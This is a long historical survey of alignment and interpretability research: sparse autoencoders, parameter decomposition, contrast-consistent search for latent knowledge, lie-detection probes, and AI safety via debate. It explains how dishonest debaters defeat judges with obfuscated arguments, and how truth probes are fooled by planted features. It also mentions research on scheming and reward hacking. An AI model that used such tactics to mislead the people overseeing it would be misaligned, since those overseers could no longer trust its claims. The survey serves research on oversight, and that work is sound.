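The researchers had little time for the project after December, but in April 2023 they posted a short update with more promising results on an extremely small model. Outsiders then took over much of the work. On 2 June, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported that the artificial-data result held up. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the replicators wrote their own and put it on GitHub. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigne supplied some of the code for generating data.

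A replication on small transformers followed two weeks later. In September, several people in this group posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), with Sharkey as supervisor. It appeared at a leading machine learning conference the next year. They used a language model to describe each feature and scored how well the description fitted. Their features scored higher on average than neurons or directions from other methods. They could also identify the features involved in a particular task more precisely. Logan Smith, a co-author, had spotted the mistake in the penalty.

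Anthropic published its own SAE paper in October 2023. Its researchers studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained SAEs with up to about 131,000 features on eight billion data points, far more than the Conjecture team had used. They described the earlier reports as independent investigations prompted by Anthropic's work on superposition.

The groups did know of each other. Conjecture's team thanked Trenton Bricken for comments in its report and cited his earlier research on autoencoders. By June 2023, Bricken was at Anthropic and had replicated the artificial-data result. He was also the first-named author of the October paper. In the review, Sharkey describes both papers as using the report's method or a slight modification of it, and estimates that the report saved Anthropic's line of work between 0.1 and 4 months. None of this shows who at Anthropic first thought of using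 SAEs, or when. The two groups probably developed the idea in parallel, with some contact.

By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was using SAEs too. Conmy and Nanda took vectors that push GPT-2 XL towards a chosen topic and used an SAE to split them into features. A single anger feature worked better than the original anger vector, but the result for weddings was mixed. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, a write-up by the interpretability company Goodfire on SAEs it trained on a Llama 3 model, lists Conjecture's interim report as its first reference.

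### Later work on singular vectors and polytopes

TransformerLens now includes the SVD method as a tool, documented at *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, that extracts singular vectors from attention heads and MLP layers. According to the documentation, results can differ between devices, and the library's default settings don't replicate the original results, presumably because TransformerLens rewrites a model's weights as it loads them. The tool takes a HookedTransformer, the class that Larson intends to remove, so someone will have to adapt the tool to keep it working.

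*Six and a Half Intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial on LessWrong, gives the readable singular vectors of transformers as a reason to learn the mathematics. Researchers have kept publishing on the subject. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions and finds separate computations within a single head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, proposes SVD as a training-free alternative to SAEs. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds that even the weakest singular vectors carry information. The Conjecture researchers had found these vectors hard to read and suspected that the network might not be using them.

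These papers show that researchers still use the idea, but not that they got it from Conjecture. Others had already applied SVD to neural networks, and Black and Millidge credited an earlier paper with translating weights into tokens. A separate group commented under their post that it had found similar patterns in image networks, including an uninformative first vector.

The polytope lens is closer to being orphaned. Its mathematics came from an established branch of deep learning theory, so it doesn't depend on anyone at Conjecture. But the team's proposal to describe a network by how it moves representations between groups of polytopes has no obvious successor. Sharkey and Braun's later publications are about SAEs and network weights. In their recent work, they still try to account for which parts of a network are active for a given input, which was the concern behind the proposal.

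### From Conjecture to Apollo Research

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had all left Conjecture by 2 June 2023, when the replication post described them as former employees. Three days earlier, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a new organisation to test AI systems for deception. Millidge ("beren") was listed among the starting members but had already left Apollo "on good terms to pursue a different opportunity". Sharkey and Braun stayed, and Apollo said it would do further work on superposition.

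The best evidence about why they left is *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously that June. It reports that many interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after Conjecture switched to cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI systems that reason in limited, human-like ways. It dates the new agenda to November 2022, so the SAE report came out after the switch had begun. It is reasonable to infer that the researchers left because interpretability was no longer a priority, but none of them seems to have confirmed this publicly.

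The same critics called most of Conjecture's research low quality and complained of "isolated observations that are not built upon". Their post appeared ten days after the first full replication of the SAE result. Their criticism fits the polytope lens, the interpretability result they singled out, better than it fits the SAE result. Sharkey later argued that the SAE report's success partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, and that the benefits of such a policy can take a long time to show.

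Apollo began with a funding gap of $1.4 million for its first year. That June, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). By August, according to an Apollo job advertisement, Braun and Lucius Bushnaq were leading the interpretability work, with Sharkey advising. They continued to work on SAEs. Sharkey thought SAEs probably missed the features that mattered most to the network's own computation, and in May 2024 Apollo published a training method meant to find them.

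### Parameter decomposition at Apollo and Goodfire

By then the team was also developing an alternative to SAEs called parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights that do the computing instead of the activations that result. In episode *41* (Filan, 2025) of the AXRP podcast, Sharkey said the method came from the problems he had noticed with SAEs and from Bushnaq's separate thinking about how to take networks apart.

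The method treats all the weights of a network as one long list θ and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The network should need only a few components for any one input, and each component should be simple. The team measured simplicity by rank, the number of terms in a matrix's SVD. Without the simplicity requirement, one component could equal the entire network, and the decomposition would explain nothing.

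The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components as follows:

1. Run the network with all the components added together.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output.
3. Keep the k most important components and run the network again with only those.
4. Adjust them so that the second output gets closer to the original network's.

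APD worked on small artificial networks, but each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. Its results were also sensitive to settings such as k.

The team had spent six months on this approach when Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) came out that December. In it, Apollo argued that the field needed an interpretability group that was outside the leading AI companies and followed their research less closely. Apollo wanted to be that group and was looking for a large funder. It had about nine months of money in reserve, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

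Apollo published APD in January 2025. By early June, Sharkey was at Goodfire. Later that month, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented the next version of the method, and all three researchers gave Goodfire addresses. The abbreviation SPD can mislead anyone tracing the work. Apollo's 2024 update used it for "sparse parameter decomposition", the method Apollo later published as APD, while Goodfire uses it for the stochastic version.

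The new version uses much smaller pieces, each of the form uvᵀ. For every input, it estimates which pieces are unnecessary, then removes random amounts of them in random combinations and checks that the output stays the same. This version needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings, but the networks it was used on were still small. In the podcast, Sharkey had hoped for a scalable method within three months to three years.

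Ten months later, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method searches for the removals that damage the output most, instead of removing pieces at random as before, so a decomposition passes only if it survives those too. At a given level of accuracy, it needed fewer active parts than transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation. It also split attention into functions that several heads perform together, which had been difficult with earlier methods. As a demonstration, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The model is smaller than GPT-2 Small, so the method is still unproven on models that people use.

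In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to an SVD that can have more terms than the matrix's rank and that accounts for how later layers use each term. This would remove the limitation the commenter pointed out in Conjecture's SVD post. The documented origin of parameter decomposition is the team's dissatisfaction with SAEs, but the method also returns to the weights that Millidge and Black had studied and the on-off switching behind the polytope lens.

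No public statement seems to explain the move from Apollo to Goodfire. Apollo's search for an interpretability funder suggests one reason, and its later work is consistent with that. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims), a product for monitoring coding agents, and governance. The project continued after the move because three of APD's five authors went together. Goodfire hosts the code for both later versions, and MATS lists Sharkey and Bushnaq as mentors, so newcomers are learning the method from two of its inventors.

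### Why the SAE result spread furthest

Millidge and Black released a notebook and a repository with their SVD post, while the SAE code stayed private, so access to code doesn't explain the difference. The resources needed for replication don't explain it either, since the SVD method needed the least of the three and didn't require running the model. The SAE result had a different practical advantage, which was that anyone could generate the artificial data, train a small autoencoder and get a score that showed whether the method had worked. To check the SVD result, people had to judge whether lists of words shared a theme, and the polytope lens had no comparable test.

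The invitation to continue probably helped because it came with a specific unsolved problem, which was to make the method work on a real language model. Black and colleagues had also listed open questions about polytopes, but these were much broader, such as how to extend the approach to transformers.

Outsiders had replicated the result and posted a paper before October 2023, so Anthropic's adoption can't have started the follow-up work, though it surely led more people to take SAEs seriously. Anthropic probably had more influence earlier, when its researchers argued that the way to understand superposition was either to find a network's many hidden features or to build networks without superposition. The SAE report offered a way to try the first option with few resources, so it already had an audience when it was published.

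The quality of each method mattered, but mostly in how well it suited that problem. SVD can't find more features than the matrix's rank, and polytopes don't give separate features at all. SAEs could in principle find separate features, and more of them than the rank, although they did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful prompts in DeepMind's later tests.

The people involved may also have made a difference. Sharkey answered the replicators' questions and supervised their paper after leaving Conjecture. Millidge did most of the work on the SVD post, according to his co-author, and had left both Conjecture and Apollo within about six months.

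## Contrast-consistent search: a result whose follow-up narrowed it

Sharkey and colleagues could check their SAEs on artificial data because they had chosen the true features themselves. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model knows, especially when a question is too hard for people to answer. In December 2022, the same month as the SAE report, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to get around this problem. Later tests undermined the paper's explanation of why CCS worked, though researchers kept parts of the method. Meanwhile, the first author took a job elsewhere and a group that continued the work ran out of grant money, so outsiders could not easily tell why CCS was falling out of favor.

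### Opposite answers to the same question

A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. Its activations may still contain the right answer. A researcher could train a linear probe to find it, but would need examples with correct labels. CCS needs only unlabelled yes-no questions:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
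2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each version's activations into a probability that the version is true, called p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

For one pair, the loss is

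loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe for giving both probabilities near 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3, the first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. A probe that always gives 0.5 scores 0 on the first term but 0.25 on the second. If p⁺ is 0.95 and p⁻ is 0.05, the loss is only 0.0025. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example this gives 0.75, which means "yes".

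A high probe output can mean either "yes" or "no", because nothing in the loss determines which end of the scale stands for truth. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy under both readings and kept the higher figure, so no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to choose between the readings without labels.

### The gain over direct answers

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, which they got by asking the model directly and taking the more probable reply. They calibrated these answers by shifting the cut-off until each reply came up half the time. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

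| Method | Labels | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component of the contrast pairs | No | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The four-point gain over calibrated answers came mostly from one model, T5, on which CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5%. The average gain on the other four models was under two points, and CCS did slightly worse on RoBERTa. The more consistent benefit was that results depended less on the prompt's wording.

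In an experiment closer to the paper's aim, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would go on answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since the researchers noted that correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect. The result therefore may not show that the model's knowledge survived a misleading prompt. They did not test CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

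The fourth row of the table, which later became important, shows the result for principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the two versions of each question, it did almost as well as CCS without using the rule that probabilities should sum to one.

### EleutherAI's elk and a project that failed

Burns went on to work on weak-to-strong generalisation at OpenAI. The code stayed on GitHub with some faults. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list, includes a missing sigmoid, the function that keeps the probe's output between 0 and 1. It also includes normalising the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which is bad practice.

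According to SourcePulse's *discovering_latent_knowledge*, the README recommends elk, an improved version from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The name stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of recovering a model's knowledge when its output can't be trusted. Elk trains faster, supports several graphics chips, and uses a small learned correction to determine which end of the scale means "true".

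In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make the method itself more reliable, since results varied a lot between runs, datasets and models. Their method, VINC, looks for the direction w that maximises wᵀAw, where A combines several wishes:

A = αA_variance + βA_paraphrase + γA_negation + σA_labels

The four terms reward a direction w along which statements differ strongly, paraphrases get the same score, a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and known true and false examples separate. Only a later version, VINC-S, includes the last term. The best w is the leading eigenvector of the matrix A, which can be computed directly, so the answer doesn't depend on a random starting point as it does in CCS.

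To test it, the team used models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023), fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The team trained probes on easy questions in prompts with "Alice", where the model answered truthfully, and tried them on hard questions in prompts with "Bob". They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

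Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648. A much simpler probe, the difference between the average activations of true and false examples, reached 0.63, and the principal component method reached 0.611. Rewarding opposite scores for negations, the central idea of CCS, made the results worse. The comparison wasn't ideal, because the contrast pairs put the models in a situation unlike their fine-tuning. Still, EleutherAI called the experimental side of the project "largely unsuccessful" and published the results "in the spirit of transparency" in a post that a later paper dates to 2024.

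### Banana and Shed

By then, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published a more damaging critique. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) disputed the claim that few features besides truth would satisfy the CCS loss.

They proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Take a property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and imagine a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is

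[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

whatever h is. It could be whether the answer is yes, or whether the question contains an even number of letters. A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfect. For any probe and any property, there is another probe with the same loss that classifies questions by that property. The second proof uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favoured low probabilities.

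The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, then added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes on activations from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, changing only the random starting point.

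The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but with them accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression, which had labels, still worked, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but the planted words were more prominent.

The researchers acknowledged that nobody would put "Banana" in a real dataset, so they also tried more natural distractions. When a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another test, the researchers wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. These probes may detect what Alice would say, though in the first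 test they might only detect whether two words in the prompt match.

A language model has to represent many people's views to predict what they will write, and each set of views can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more logical rules to the loss might therefore not single out the model's own knowledge, and Farquhar and colleagues expected future unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

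Others had raised parts of this objection earlier. Robert Huben suggested in December 2022 that a model might contain many truth-like features. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that, by Burns's own figures, most of the method's performance came from the contrast pairs rather than the loss. DeepMind's experiments supported Emmons's point, since CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Burns had changed jobs but still saw the criticism, because he commented on a draft of the DeepMind paper.

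### Cadenza Labs and Cluster-Norm

Cadenza Labs, a group of four MATS alumni, had worked on elk with EleutherAI. In September 2023 Cadenza made its own copy of the code because elk's developers had turned to probes that need labels. Cadenza thought unsupervised probes were more promising for supervising AI systems that know more than people do.

Their grant from the Long-Term Future Fund ended that same month. They applied for another at the end of October and, while waiting, appealed for donations on Manifund. The minimum they asked for would have paid four people for three months. Donations on the group's Manifund page total $7,710, which would have given each of the four about $640 a month over that period. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the group at three full-time people, "self-funded / volunteers", with no announced funding. The funding entry isn't quite right,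 given the donations and the earlier grant, but it describes the group's situation fairly well.

Cadenza published its answer to the DeepMind critique in July 2024, and a leading conference on language processing accepted it that year. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, first explained why a planted word can fool a linear probe at all. "Banana" appears in both versions of a question, so a feature for that word alone would give p⁺ = p⁻ and a high loss. But models also seem to represent combinations of features. Consider one that is active when exactly one of "Banana" and "positive" is present:

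| Last word of the prompt | Version with "positive" | Version with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 |

The two values in each row sum to one and neither is a half, so the loss is zero, even though the feature contains no information about the review. Subtracting the average over the whole dataset doesn't remove the feature, because each word appears in half the prompts.

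Cluster-Norm averages the activations of the two versions of each question, clusters the questions by these averages, and normalises each cluster separately by subtracting its average. If every prompt in a cluster ends in "Banana", the misleading feature has the same value in all the "positive" versions, so subtraction removes it. Subtraction should leave the answer intact because each question has one true and one false version, and their average should contain little information about which version is true.

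On Mistral-7B with planted words, this raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% and the principal component method's from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression reached 94%. With Alice's stated opinions, CCS's accuracy rose from 56% to 77%, but the principal component method's hardly changed.

Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions affected CCS less than DeepMind had reported. They couldn't reproduce the result of the experiment about companies on any of three models, and ordinary CCS scored well on all of them. None of these models was among the three DeepMind used, and Chinchilla isn't public, so this doesn't refute the original result. The difference suggests that how easily a probe is misled depends on the model.

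Cluster-Norm didn't help with the deeper problem that a probe may find something other than the model's own knowledge. DeepMind had shown that telling a model it was reading the answers of a careful Professor Smith could change a probe's accuracy. Laurito and colleagues repeated this with a set of true and false claims. CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt, and Cluster-Norm changed neither figure by more than a point. The professor prompt contains no distracting word for Cluster-Norm to subtract. The probe may be finding the model's prediction of what the professor would know, which neither method can separate from what the model itself knows.

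### From latent knowledge to lie detection

Much of the later work uses labels. Mallen and Belrose's best method on their quirky models was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which keeps Burns's data preparation but drops the loss. By 2025, Arb Research still listed Burns under eliciting latent knowledge and had a separate entry for detecting lies and deception, where it listed Cadenza.

Probes trained with labels also have trouble with unfamiliar situations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to other formats. It is also hard to know whether a test model is lying, because a model trained to give a false answer might have come to treat that answer as true. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that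 many existing test models fail to show a belief that contradicts what they say, which makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. They therefore built 13 reasoning models and checked the models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning.

In July 2026, Cadenza ran a lie-detection contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers access to large models. Nineteen teams competed for $50,000 in prizes. EleutherAI (2026) entered and described its best method as mostly fact-checking. A smaller, trusted model answers the question itself, breaks the suspect model's reply into separate claims, and judges whether any is false. This reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data without looking inside the suspect model. Adding the probabilities the suspect model produced when asked to assess its own reply, plus a probe for some cases, raised the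 average to 0.945. All five linear probes the team examined scored lies as more honest than truthful replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

A judge that reads replies is therefore the better tool for detecting many present-day lies. But it needs the right answer, and CCS was meant for questions that nobody outside the model can answer. EleutherAI raised the same concern about judges weaker than the model they assess. The contest mostly measured a different ability, and the original problem remains open.

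The code has been kept in several repositories. SourcePulse's 2026 page on Burns's repository dates the last change to about two years earlier and shows no current activity. Cadenza's copy of elk became a library called CCS-Lib. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing it, appeared in a software journal in October 2025, almost two years after submission. The library uses VINC by default, although CCS is available. An older copy under EleutherAI's account is labelled "under active development". Ecosyste.ms lists its last update as February 2024, but that record dates from the day of the update, so it can't show when work there stopped. Someone who starts from Burns's README has to go through elk to find the library that Cadenza now hosts.

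### Lack of people or failed tests

Public signs at the end of 2023 suggested that CCS was short of people. Burns had left, elk's developers had moved on to other work, and the group still working on unsupervised probes was asking the public for money to pay salaries. In its appeal, the group mentioned two months of work on a paper with EleutherAI, probably the failed spring project, since the dates and people fit. It didn't say how the work had turned out, so an outsider could easily have concluded that the idea only needed another grant.

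The choices of funded groups are better evidence. The 2024 survey lists EleutherAI's interpretability group at six full-time people and $2.6 million in announced funding over two years, so it could have continued with CCS. It kept working on latent knowledge but switched to using labels, which suggests that its members had lost confidence in the unsupervised approach, although EleutherAI doesn't give this as the reason. Cadenza continued with far less money, so funding doesn't seem to explain which group kept going.

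When a lead stops for lack of people, the last published experiments usually leave it looking promising but unresolved. Watkins's work on " petertodd" ended that way. In the case of CCS, both critics and people who had tried to improve the method tested its central claim. Their experiments are evidence against the loss as a way of identifying truth, but not against contrast pairs, and they leave open whether some other unsupervised method could work.

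Until EleutherAI published its negative result, nobody outside the project could make these distinctions. A newcomer might have spent months adding paraphrases to CCS without knowing that a team had already tried it and gained almost nothing. The post gives the scores for each combination of terms and links to the code. Its authors thought paraphrases might still be worth trying again on more capable models, and a team that does so can start from those scores.

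## AI safety via debate: a research agenda that stopped at one lab and resumed elsewhere

CCS was an attempt to recover what a model knows about questions that people can't check. In debate, an older proposal for the same problem, researchers have a second model argue against the first instead of reading the first model's activations. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Trials there with human debaters ran into a serious flaw in 2020. The protocols designed to deal with it came years later from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving worked in turn.

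### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. One gains exactly what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle.

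"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare beaches or weather, because two strong debaters focus immediately on the issue that decides the question.

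The same approach can break up a huge calculation. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to add a few figures and check whether that number is prime.

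Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in the class NP, while a judge of a long debate can handle those in PSPACE. PSPACE is thought to be much larger and includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.

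### The first experiment

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier they had trained to recognise a digit from a few random non-blank pixels. Two programs with access to the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. Neither could alter a pixel, but the program arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones.

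| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its answer | Debate, liar committed to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar had a fair chance even when it had to commit to a digit, because the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits succeeded. In most successful lies, the liar claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only non-blank pixels, so the honest debater could not show that part of an 8 was missing.

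The programs were not trained to debate. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations and scored them using the judge itself. The experiment therefore showed that the honest side wins this game when both sides play well, but not that training would produce honest players. The researchers also had people argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. The honest side usually won, but these games were informal and the researchers reported no figures.

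### Human debaters and obfuscated arguments

Irving then hired Beth Barnes, who ran trials at OpenAI with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described several ways in which dishonest debaters won and the rules they added in response:

- Some debaters avoided precise answers, so each side had to list its claims, and the debate followed one of them at a time.
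- Some used an ambiguous word and later picked the meaning that suited them. With AI debaters, the new rules would save a copy of the debater at the time of the statement, so that the opponent could question a copy that didn't know where the debate had gone since.
- Some could stall by returning to the same question, so choosing the next topic cost points.

The researchers couldn't fix the obfuscated arguments problem. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater gives a long chain of plausible steps, and both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

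Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody had found. A quick test shows, without revealing the factors, that the number isn't prime. The liar claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who knew which one could use that to find the factors. Bob therefore can't name the false claim, as he always could in the prime-counting example.

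They didn't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, a liar repeatedly picks a subclaim that sounds relevant and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the liar's answer were wrong. After ten such independent subclaims, at least one is almost certainly false, and the liar can use it to support the wrong answer. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

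Honest arguments could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of them as trees of subquestions, and each had more than 20 entries with much of the tree still to fill in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to check by random sampling, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

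### Why the trials at OpenAI ended

Staff departures don't explain why the trials got stuck. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and recalls discussing alignment there with Amodei in 2018 or 2019. The 2020 report thanks him for comments but doesn't list him among the researchers, which suggests that he had already left. LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists his next post as leader of DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. Christiano was still working on the trials when the obstacle appeared, and AXRP introduced Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2021. These records only set limits on the departure dates. The later departures could help explain why nobody at OpenAI restarted the trials.

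The technical obstacle is the best-documented cause. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said the team quickly found and fixed flaws until it found obfuscated arguments and "stuck on that one". Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix. They had begun to think about how to trust what a model learns from data without checking each answer through debate, and they expected machine learning experiments or theory to help more with that than further human trials.

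There is little evidence about OpenAI's priorities, and the company doesn't seem to have announced that it was abandoning debate. Irving remembers that Amodei already expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew, and that he himself was less confident of this. His account shows that two of the proposal's authors disagreed, but not that the company made a decision.

Part of the idea survived in simpler work on written critiques, each of which is roughly the first exchange of a debate. William Saunders, who had built the web interface for the trials, was first author of a 2022 study which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but also become better critics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) builds on that study.

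### Doubly-efficient debate and the first language-model debaters

At DeepMind, Irving worked on the theory with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In 2023 they proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge each need only a realistic amount of computing power. They avoided obfuscated arguments by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Debaters could no longer split a claim into ever smaller ones.

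Writing out the full argument takes a lot of work. A model that had written a large program, for example, would have to document how and why every piece worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In a 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen explained that an argument a person can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Splitting claims had been attractive because it avoided writing all this out.

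*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes other researchers' tests of shorter debates. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, but the debates didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

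Results with language models improved in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results when debaters and judges had the same information. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate by playing against themselves, which made judges more accurate.

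"AI safety via debate" (2018) recommended hiding information from the judge as a substitute for debaters cleverer than the judge. The advantage a debater gets from quoting a hidden text may not carry over to questions where everyone has the same facts but only the AI can follow the reasoning. Results without hidden information were mixed, which is a reason for caution. These debates also provide little evidence about the 2020 obstacle. Even in 2026, Irving said that models' back-and-forth reasoning broke down after a few turns, which leaves little room for a long obfuscated argument.

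### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025) was the most direct answer to the obstacle. Irving was then at the UK AI Security Institute, while his two co-authors were still at Google DeepMind. The paper returned to splitting claims but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is.

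Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. They continue with that subclaim, splitting it again, until they reach one that a person can judge. In the last round, Alice's reward is

s × (truth − p)

where p is Bob's probability, truth is 1 if the person accepts the subclaim and 0 otherwise, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob's reward is the opposite. Earlier rounds have smaller rewards, which depend on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent from one level to the next.

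Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says just that: one of the ten is false, and each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives the whole argument a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

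0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

In the OpenAI trials, the dishonest debater won because the honest one couldn't find the flaw in the argument. Under the new rules, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. Just saying they are too high doesn't help her, and failing to find a mistake counts against her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that work about this well. He adjusts them by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, until she can't tell them from the truth. He needs computing power comparable to hers, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits her argument into a few parts at a time.

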